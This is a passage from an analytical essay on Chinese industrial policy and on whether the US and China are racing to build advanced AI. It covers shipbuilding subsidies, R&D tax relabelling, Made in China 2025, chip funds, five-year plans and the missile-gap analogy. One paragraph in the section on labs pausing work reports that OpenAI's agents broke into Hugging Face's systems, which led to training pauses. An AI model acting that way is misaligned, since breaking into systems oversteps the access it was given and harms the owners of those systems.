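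About 70 percent of China's expansion came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean shipyards, and the researchers found no sign that yards learned from one another's experience. In the terms used for AI models, the policy gave China a lead but did little for the pace. Beijing may have had other goals. The extra ships cut freight rates by about 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though nobody has worked out how much of the extra trade was a gain. Warship production in the same yards rose several times over, but the evidence on warships is only suggestive.

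### Which companies get subsidies

Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) used a language model and manual checks to sort these subsidies into seven purposes, including research, new equipment and employment. Disclosed subsidies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. They came from every level of government, including some villages.

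They then compared subsidies with *total factor productivity*, how much a company produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. More productive companies received less money, and companies' productivity grew more slowly after they got a subsidy. Subsidies for research or new equipment did no better than other subsidies. SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, which summarises the version of the study published in 2023, reports that size was the best predictor of which companies got money. Employment rose after companies received subsidies, but the summary reports that the extra jobs later disappeared. Companies may have been adjusting their staff numbers to qualify.

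This is limited evidence that subsidies do harm, because if officials rescue struggling companies, those companies will probably grow slowly afterwards whether or not the subsidy hurt them. Branstetter and his co-authors call their analysis largely descriptive for that reason. The analysis also leaves out cheap credit, cheap land and all unlisted companies. The finding is still evidence against the idea that Chinese officials reliably identify the companies with the best prospects.

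The effects may be different for small companies, but the findings depend on the method. Two studies of Innofund, a national grant scheme for small technology firms, matched recipients with similar firms and found that the grants raised patents, exports and productivity. A third study, by Wang, Li and Furman, used the fund's internal records to compare applicants near the approval cut-off that did and did not receive grants, and found that grants made no difference to survival, patents or later venture funding. The third design is more convincing because applicants on either side of a cut-off should be nearly identical, whereas matching can miss whatever impressed the judges.

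### Research that exists only on paper

China's InnoCom programme cuts a company's income tax rate from the standard 25 percent to 15 percent if its R&D spending passes a threshold. Since 2008 the threshold has been 3 percent of sales for large companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones. The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, so a small increase in R&D spending that takes it past the threshold can save it a large amount of tax.

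A company with sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million might spend 2.5 percent of its sales, or 7.5 million, on research. Spending another 1.5 million would bring it to 3 percent and save it 3 million in tax. The company would gain from this even if the research were worthless. It would gain more by relabelling 1.5 million yuan of ordinary office costs as research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found in confidential tax records that companies responded to the tax cuts both by doing more research and by relabelling other expenses as research. Far more companies reported research spending just above the thresholds for the tax cuts than just below them. In 2011 the tax cuts raised reported research by 25 percent among large firms, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. But other administrative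 costs dropped sharply at the same thresholds, as they would if companies were relabelling them as research. Chen and his co-authors fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. They also estimate that doubling a firm's real research would raise its productivity by 9 percent.

If the same share applied to all Chinese companies in 2024, which nobody has shown, China's real R&D would have been about $840 billion, compared with $1,028 billion in the OECD's figures. This estimate corrects only the R&D that companies carry out, which is 77 percent of the total. But enforcement has changed since 2011. American companies also have tax reasons to relabel spending as R&D, so a fair ranking of the two countries would need the same correction for both.

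The programme may still be worth having. Checking a few companies near a threshold is easier than checking every company that claims an ordinary tax credit. Where cheating is common, a threshold can therefore produce more real research for each yuan of lost tax. Chen and his co-authors find that the programme breaks even in welfare terms if doubling average research across the economy raises every firm's productivity by 6.9 percent through shared ideas. Other studies often find larger effects.

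Which firms do the research also matters. König, Song and colleagues (2020), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, modelled Chinese manufacturers between 2007 and 2012 as choosing between copying better firms and inventing for themselves. Firms far behind the leaders learn most by copying, which offers little to firms near the front. In the data, size was a better predictor than productivity of whether a firm did research, probably because large firms with state connections get cheap credit that small, more productive firms cannot. Research spending raised productivity, but less than in Taiwan.

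In the model, a moderate research subsidy speeds up growth, but a very large one slows it down because it leads backward firms to stop copying. König, Song and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Innovation versus imitation*, a summary for general readers, that getting the right firms to do research matters at least as much as getting more of it done. The estimates end in 2012, when Chinese firms were further from the frontier and had more to copy, so this advice may be out of date for the most advanced firms.

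### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 the government announced *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year plan to upgrade manufacturing in ten industries, including robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles, new materials, and medicines. The plan's technical roadmap set targets for market share and self-sufficiency that alarmed foreign governments. The United States cited the plan when it imposed tariffs in 2018, and Chinese officials stopped using the name soon afterwards, though the government continued to support the industries.

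The government has never published a list of the companies it helped under Made in China 2025. Listed companies had disclosed 285,977 subsidies with a meaningful description by the end of 2018, but only 109 of these mentioned the plan. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore searched annual reports for the plan's name and counted 1,120 of 3,486 listed companies as likely beneficiaries. They then compared the manufacturers in this group with other manufacturers, before and after each beneficiary first mentioned the plan.

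Companies that named the plan received more subsidies for innovation but showed little sign of higher research spending, more patents, better productivity or larger profits. According to SCCEI, the version published in 2024 found that their research spending rose as a share of sales, but found no clear gain in patents or productivity. This is consistent with companies relabelling other spending as research, though real research can also take more than three or four years to produce results.

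The design would probably miss some of the plan's effects. A company can benefit without naming the plan in its annual report, and companies that named it were more productive beforehand. More importantly, some of the help went to whole industries. If a city tells its hospitals to buy Chinese scanners, every Chinese scanner maker gains, including those in the comparison group, so the measured difference between the two groups is zero.

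Rhodium Group, an American research firm, looked at industries and found considerable success. Chinese firms took market share from established foreign companies in every targeted sector. They became competitive worldwide in electric vehicles, drones, ships, solar power and high-speed rail, and China relied less on imports of many critical goods. China has yet to close the hardest gaps and still depends on foreign companies for advanced drugs, commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and the newest chips. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms, commissioned the work, and part of the evidence comes from a survey of those members. Of the foreign companies surveyed, 62 percent expected Chinese rivals to catch up within five to ten years.

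An industry's growth under Made in China 2025 does not show how much it would have grown without the plan. In 2008, years before the plan began, Chinese firms already supplied 79 percent of the country's heart stents, up from 5 percent four years earlier, and 40 percent of the world's solar cells. In the MERICS report *Made in China 2025*, Mischer credits the plan with upgrading many of its ten industries, and adds that Beijing's priorities shifted towards secure supply chains. A government that wants to withstand an embargo may accept factories that lose money.

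According to Rhodium Group, Chinese firms progressed fastest where production needed a lot of capital, where there was a large home market, often with state support, or where no foreign company had yet established a lead. These conditions are more useful for predictions than the group's list of winners. Batteries met all three. Frontier AI meets the first and roughly met the third when ChatGPT appeared, but the original plan did not include it. New medicines mainly meet the second, now that public insurance pays for them.

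This support draws engineers and loans away from other industries. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses company reports and land sales to estimate the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors. It puts the total at about 4 percent of national income a year, compared with the 2.7 percent that the whole country spends on research. It also estimates that the resulting distortions lower the economy's productivity by about 1.2 percent. This productivity estimate covers the present misallocation of resources and would not include military value or benefits that arrive in 20 years.

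*China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that state intervention in China is spreading to every stage of production, from raw materials to software and services.

### Government data and government money in AI

The clearest evidence that the Chinese state has helped an AI industry comes from facial recognition. Police forces buy software to identify people in surveillance video, and the companies that supply it gain access to the video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) examined whether this access made the companies better at other work.

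"Data-intensive Innovation and the State: Evidence from AI Firms in China" compares companies that won contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras, and so received a lot of data, to companies whose contracts came from forces with few. The companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop significantly more software for commercial customers. Both kinds of contract brought money and prestige, and the main difference between them was the data, so the data is probably the cause.

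The Chinese state wanted facial recognition for surveillance, and a commercial software industry developed as a by-product. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and that the purchases then helped to suppress protest. They argue that an autocratic government and its AI suppliers can strengthen each other. A democracy could also offer companies government data, but voters might object to sharing data from surveillance.

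The advantage of access to police data may not extend to language models, because they learn mostly from open-web text and specialised exercises, and police forces have little of either. Medical records might be a closer parallel, since a state that runs most hospitals holds data that drug developers want, but the study does not test this.

The state has also become one of China's largest venture investors. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compared government venture funds with private ones. The government funds invested in more places and chose companies that looked less promising at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often invested in them after the government did.

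One explanation is that local officials find good companies in cities that private investors never visit. Another is that percentage growth exaggerates the progress of companies that start with few products. A company that goes from two software products to four grows by 100 percent, while one that goes from 20 to 30 grows by only 50 percent despite adding five times as many. Government backing may also bring government customers. The study does suggest that public money attracted private money rather than simply replacing it. It provides less evidence about companies at the frontier, such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund.

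### The chip fund

The best-known state fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys stakes in chip companies. It began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and the government added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The three total roughly $95 billion at market exchange rates, about a third of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025.

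In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, the head of the national chip investment fund, and they detained several people who had managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, who had built Tsinghua Unigroup into one of China's main chip groups with help from the fund, received a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes. Tsinghua Unigroup had already defaulted on its debts in 2020. Projects backed by local governments also failed. HSMC, a Wuhan company that had promised a 128 billion yuan plant, closed in 2021 without starting production.

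The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes industrial policy, argues that failures in Chinese chips and aircraft greatly outnumber successes. That would also be true of most private venture funds, which can still make money from a few large winners. Yangtze Memory, a Tsinghua Unigroup company that the Big Fund backed, became a serious producer of storage chips, and Rhodium Group lists memory among the sectors where China cut its dependence on imports. The newest Chinese processors, however, are still far behind Nvidia's.

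There is no good estimate of what the Big Fund achieved. It bought into companies that were already the strongest in China, and after 2019 American export controls drove Chinese customers to the same companies. To isolate the fund's effect, a researcher would need to compare these companies with similar chip makers that it did not invest in, and there are hardly any. The corruption cases show that some managers were stealing or taking bribes, but not how much of the money reached factories.

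### Does state power explain both countries' success in AI?

Some political scientists believe these evaluations miss the main point, which is that states built the AI industries of both leading countries. A paper by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, summarised in Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race*, gives the United States and China yes-or-no scores on regulation, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. It concludes that government investment and military integration were decisive and that a thriving private sector was not essential.

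The method almost guarantees this kind of answer. It compares two countries that both count as leaders, so a factor will look necessary if, and only if, both have it. Nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council would pass the same test. For private dynamism to fail it, one of the two countries must have been scored as lacking it, which is strange given Silicon Valley in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

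The scoring of chips has a similar problem. The United States counts as more dependent than China because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make its best chips. But laboratories need access to chips, wherever they are made. American companies can buy the chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, and they have far more compute than Chinese companies.

A fair test would include countries that spent heavily and did not lead. Soviet computing, for example, had government money and military customers but fell years behind. The researchers say future work should add Europe, Japan and India. They also attribute the shrinking American lead on the Arena, from about 9 percent in early 2024 to under 2 percent a year later, partly to Chinese state coordination. Those percentages mean little, and the model that nearly closed the gap in early 2025 was DeepSeek's R1.

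Governments were early and generous customers for technologies that later became commercial, such as American integrated circuits in the 1960s and Chinese facial recognition in the 2010s. They also paid for most of the universities that trained the researchers. Neither example shows that a state can choose the next frontier model or gives reason to think that private money is unimportant.

### When the state slowed its own companies

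The Chinese government has restricted technology companies as well as supported them. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. That July they began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York, and banned companies that taught school subjects from making a profit. In August they limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

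The Chinese technology sector lost more than $1 trillion in market value from its peak, but this loss to shareholders does not show how much research was lost. Lockdowns, a property collapse and rising American interest rates also hurt Chinese companies between 2020 and 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the crackdown's effect. Comparing education and games companies with chip makers, which the state was encouraging, would not work well either, because some of the money and engineers that left the first group went to the second, as some officials wanted. Still, Alibaba and Tencent were among the few Chinese companies rich enough to train large models, and they spent those two years cutting costs and placating regulators.

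China's final rules for chatbots were milder than the draft. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the internet regulator published draft rules requiring everything a model generated to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met. The final version, in force from August, requires providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts models that are not offered to the public in China. Public services must respect "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to test a model on at least 2,000 questions and ensure that it refuses at least 95 percent of those it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of a separate set that it should answer.

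Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. China's approval rules therefore delayed its full public release by about five months at most, since the product may not have been ready in March. The rules delay adoption more than research, because a company can train and test a model while it waits for permission, and can publish the weights for foreign users.

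Government pressure to use Chinese chips affects AI research directly. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The company had persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model later than planned. The following month the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China. By November, according to Reuters, the government was requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The January 2026 instruction to hold off on the H200 followed the same policy.

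Beijing accepts slower progress on AI models now so that Huawei and other chipmakers have customers to learn from, as Chinese train makers did. The policy may succeed if Chinese chips improve quickly. But the train makers had foreign partners who were required to share their designs, and Huawei has no such partners. The state wants both the best models and its own chips, and its power to give orders does not remove the conflict between these goals.

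### The 2026 biotechnology plan as a test

Few Chinese plans set goals that an outsider could easily check, but the five-year biotechnology plan published in September 2026 has several. BioSpace and Liu's *Keep medicine out of the US-China tech war* describe them.

| Goal for 2030 | What it implies | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Originate at least 25% of the world's first-in-class drugs | Five or six a year at recent rates of approval | Whether it covers drugs on sale, newly approved or in development |
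| Originate at least five drugs that sell more than $1 billion a year | Four more, if zanubrutinib counts | Whether BeOne, now based in Basel, is Chinese |
| Raise sales of new medicines by 20% a year | Sales 2.5 times as high after five years | Which medicines count as new |
| Reach $521.8 billion in industry revenue | A much larger industry, original or not | Which companies and products count, and the exchange rate |

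The goal for first-in-class drugs matters most because it concerns the frontier. Jeremy Levin of Ovid Therapeutics told BioSpace it was "extraordinarily ambitious", but it is not absurd. L.E.K. Consulting counted about 160 Phase I programmes with new targets in China and 240 in the United States. If the rest of the world had 200, China's share would be 27 percent. But the 200 is only a guess, and most programmes that enter Phase I never reach patients.

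Licensing deals give some idea of what foreign companies expect from Chinese drugs. Liu reports that Novo Nordisk agreed to pay Jiangsu Hengrui up to $2.6 billion for an experimental obesity pill, including $300 million upfront, before any human trial. The upfront share was 12 percent, compared with an average of 5 percent for Chinese deals in 2025. The pill's appeal, however, is that patients would take it once a week, while rival pills have to be taken every day. Novo Nordisk is paying for a better version of a known kind of treatment, which would help China towards the billion-dollar goal but not the first-in-class one.

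Timing also limits what can be learned from the result. A drug usually takes at least six years to go from first human trial to approval, so most of the drugs that could count in 2030 were already in trials when the government published the plan. Their number depends mainly on what companies, insurers and regulators did after 2015. Most drugs inspired by the plan will appear in the mid-2030s.

A single year would also be a noisy measure. The US regulator has recently approved 20 to 24 first-in-class drugs a year. If China's true share were 25 percent, it would average five or six out of 22, but chance alone could easily make it three or eight. Approvals from 2028 to 2030 would total about 66 drugs, and China would need 16 or 17 of them for a 25 percent share. A total below ten would be hard to explain by chance.

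The shipbuilders met their targets early, but the subsidies returned only 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan spent. A 2030 evaluation of the biotechnology plan should therefore consider its cost, and whether China's share grew faster in the diseases the plan favoured than in other diseases.

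## Official documents and spending: is there a state-run race to advanced AI?

In its 2026 biotechnology plan, the Chinese government committed to numerical targets that outsiders can check. Official documents on AI are vaguer. People in Washington and Beijing have each read the other side's AI documents as proof of a race, but whether they are right depends on what they mean by "race".

| What "race" can mean | Who acts | Records it would leave |
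|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between firms | Companies and investors | Hiring, chip purchases, hurried releases |
| Competition for users and markets | Companies, often with diplomatic help | Adoption targets, export promotion, cheap or free models |
| State support for an industry | Ministries and local governments | Subsidies, tax relief, government purchases |
| A state programme to build the most advanced AI first | A central agency with authority over laboratories | A large dedicated budget, orders to named laboratories, central allocation of chips, secrecy |

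Companies compete, and both governments support their AI industries and want foreigners to use their models. That a state is running a programme to be first is a much stronger claim.

A secret programme would leave fewer records, but outsiders can sometimes detect the secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. In AI, similar signs would be leading researchers no longer attending conferences or a laboratory suddenly ceasing to release models, though commercial secrecy would look much the same from outside.

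### China's plans

The Chinese government first set long-term goals for AI in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in the plan that developed countries were making AI a major strategy and that China had to seize the initiative, which is how a government in a race would reason. It wanted China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

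The figures for those dates are targets for the size of the industry, not for what AI systems can do. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030, which implies growth of about 21 percent a year. The cabinet praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big projects, but it also adopted a "Market-Dominant" principle that left technical choices to companies. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

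In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI+" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The plan promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, though the cabinet did not specify 70 percent of what. If every new phone with an AI assistant counts, the target is easy to meet. The plan covers research on the models themselves in one short paragraph, among eight supporting measures.

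Ministries have since turned the plan into instructions for their own fields. One document, translated by CSET, calls for deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Education issued instructions for schools and universities in its *"AI + Education" Action Plan*.

The national five-year plan for 2026–30, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, comes closest to setting a goal of general AI. In Euclera's English translation, a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan's chapters on AI give no date, budget or responsible agency for that goal.

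The same chapters promise nationwide "monitoring and scheduling" of computing power, with the stated purpose of matching supply with demand and making computing cheaper for small companies. This sounds like the central control that a crash programme would need, but the planners want markets to drive construction, and they propose only feasibility studies for the very largest computing clusters.

The plan's most urgent language, its promise of "extraordinary measures", concerns reliance on foreign technology, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The planners want "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, among other things. These are mostly goods that foreigners could stop selling to China. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech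 and AI* (2026) instead links the promise to China's bid to lead in AI and other fields.

### Two readings of the Chinese documents

The strongest case that the Chinese government is pursuing artificial general intelligence comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from California. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and fund research on large models. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. The foundation argues that wide use of AI and frontier research support each other, so adoption targets don't show that the government lacks interest in general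 AI.

The institute is evidence of state interest, but the leading Chinese models come from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. The other evidence is weaker. Competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui rewarded AI applications, and Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI, as the foundation acknowledges. The foundation also cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty, but that shows only what a company believes. If a target for putting AI in factories also counts as a step towards AGI, hardly any Chinese document could count against the theory of a state-run race.

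Analysts disagree about when the goal first appeared, because the Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Trivium China calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* mentions an earlier use at a Politburo session in 2023 and describes the new wording as "deliberately cautious". A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* traces the phrase to 2017 and prefers the milder translation, "general-purpose AI".

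Most other readings emphasise the use of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the leadership's tone "remarkably subdued". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and similar systems.

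The Chinese government's conduct fits this reading better. It told companies to hold off on buying Nvidia chips that would have helped them train better models, and it promotes open-weight models, which let foreign rivals use what Chinese laboratories build. Neither policy makes sense for a government trying to reach AGI first and alone. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that the government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, but that figure cannot settle the question because it does not separate AI from the other fields or identify a single programme.

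A military programme could exist without appearing in these documents. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems. Armed forces can buy such systems without trying to build general AI, but they would have reasons to keep any attempt to do so secret.

### What the American government has ordered

The best-known public call for a state programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed giving AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and giving their supplies the Defense Department's highest priority rating. Critics noted that its report offered little evidence of a similar Chinese programme.

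President Donald Trump's administration adopted the language of a race, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, does not create a state laboratory to build the most advanced model. The plan lists more than 90 other measures, such as faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation and the export of American chips and models. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest "ecosystem" sets the standards. By that definition, the country with the most users and suppliers wins, even if another country builds the best model first.

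American wording has become as hard to translate as Chinese wording. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". This may only mean that America is competing in AI, because Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. A reader in Beijing might take it as a plan to build machines far cleverer than people.

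The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project. His order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up science, through the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages $18 million each, and the total is under 2 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

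AI developers have also committed $2.4 billion worth of compute to the mission, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The laboratories are supplying compute to government science, whereas in a state programme to build the best model the government would supply it to them.

Chinese officials still noticed the mission. Trivium China quotes an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Communist Party's Central Party School, that explains why China needed "extraordinary measures". The article lists "Project Genesis" among the unconventional methods that other governments use to compete. It is commentary and does not show that the American programme caused the Chinese policy.

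### The laboratories pause and the governments talk

Some of the best AI laboratories paused work in 2026, which a government racing to be first would not want. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, and Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The companies made these decisions themselves, after failures in their own safeguards.

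Trump opposed a general slowdown. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and a committee to oversee the teams running the controls. In early December they told the government that they would hire the auditors by the end of the year and convene the committee by 31 January 2027. None of these promises sets a timetable for building more capable models or gives officials control of a laboratory's chips.

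The government's new Super Intelligence Force also looks more like an oversight body than an effort to build advanced AI. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter includes whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government.

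The pauses are weaker evidence about rivalry between the companies themselves. American laboratories were about half a year ahead of Chinese ones, so pausing for a few weeks reduced that lead only slightly. A laboratory level with its closest competitor might not pause.

The US and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which match closely except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release.

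Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

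The dispute over chips and export controls remained open at the same meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told the other leaders that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "stifle" the technology, as quoted in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Talks do not rule out a race, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles.

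### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation on safety harder and may persuade governments to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first, and that Americans who cited one were helping to bring about a real race.

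A simple game shows when this can happen. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival racing.

value of racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

value of holding back = 4(1 − p)

Racing is the better choice if p is more than one third. Commentators who raise a government's estimate of p from a quarter to a half can therefore start a race, even though the rival has done nothing new. But if racing while the rival holds back is worth 5, racing is worth 5 − 3p, which is always more than the 4 − 4p from holding back. The government would then race whatever commentators said.

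Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable a solo lead would be. People who think the first country to build AGI would permanently dominate the others value it very highly. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters most if both governments would rather hold back together.

Another reply is that a gap in capability matters whatever anyone intends. A private company may build a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and its government can then demand to use it. Leaders can also change their intentions in a week, while a rival may need years to build chip factories. This is a good reason to test foreign models and strengthen defences. It is a weaker reason for a crash programme, because faster American progress gives Chinese laboratories better models to copy. The argument also depends on accurate estimates of the rival's capabilities.

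### The missile gap

American officials got such an estimate badly wrong after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Intelligence agencies predicted that it could have about 100 of these missiles within about two years and 500 soon afterwards. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

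Analysts did not know what the Soviet government had ordered, so they had estimated what its factories could make. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy were more sceptical. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Dwight Eisenhower had reconnaissance photographs that made him doubt the missile gap, but he could not publish them without revealing how he got them.

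Kennedy's administration expanded the American force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the gap that had been imaginary in 1960 was now real. The American build-up was one cause, along with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the ambitions of Soviet generals.

The same errors are possible in AI. An analyst can infer a secret programme from China's engineers and electricity, or mistake a founder's boast about AGI for government policy. Companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation benefit when a rival looks frightening, as the Air Force did. But the gap between released AI models is much easier to measure, because anyone can test them, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. Unreleased models and government plans are still hard to assess.

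Governments also underestimate rivals. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a *general-purpose technology*, one useful in almost every industry, changes the balance of power through slow adoption across the whole economy. He therefore thinks the contest to be first is the wrong one to watch. German firms led the world in synthetic dyes before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits its wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the many ordinary engineers its colleges trained to work with them. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and parts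 of the chip industry, but American companies put computers to use more widely.

A lead at the frontier may matter less than it seems, because productivity also depends on how many workers use the models. Suppose country X's models make their users 10 percent more productive and 30 percent of workers use them, while country Y's older models add 8 percent and 60 percent use them. Productivity rises by 3 percent in X and 4.8 percent in Y.

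A country's use of AI can differ widely from its national power. A Microsoft study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations ranked the United States 24th for the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders. Widespread use alone will not make either of them a great power, because national power also depends on the size of the economy.

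If Ding is right, China's "AI+" plan is a more serious challenge to the United States than its clause on general AI. His earlier work gives a reason for doubt, since he found that China was much worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Setting a 90 percent adoption target does not fix that weakness, particularly if officials can count phones toward it.

Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and none involved a technology that could improve itself. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the leading country could extend its lead within months, before wide adoption had much effect. A lead in cyber attack could also matter immediately, even if only a few hundred people in one agency used the model.
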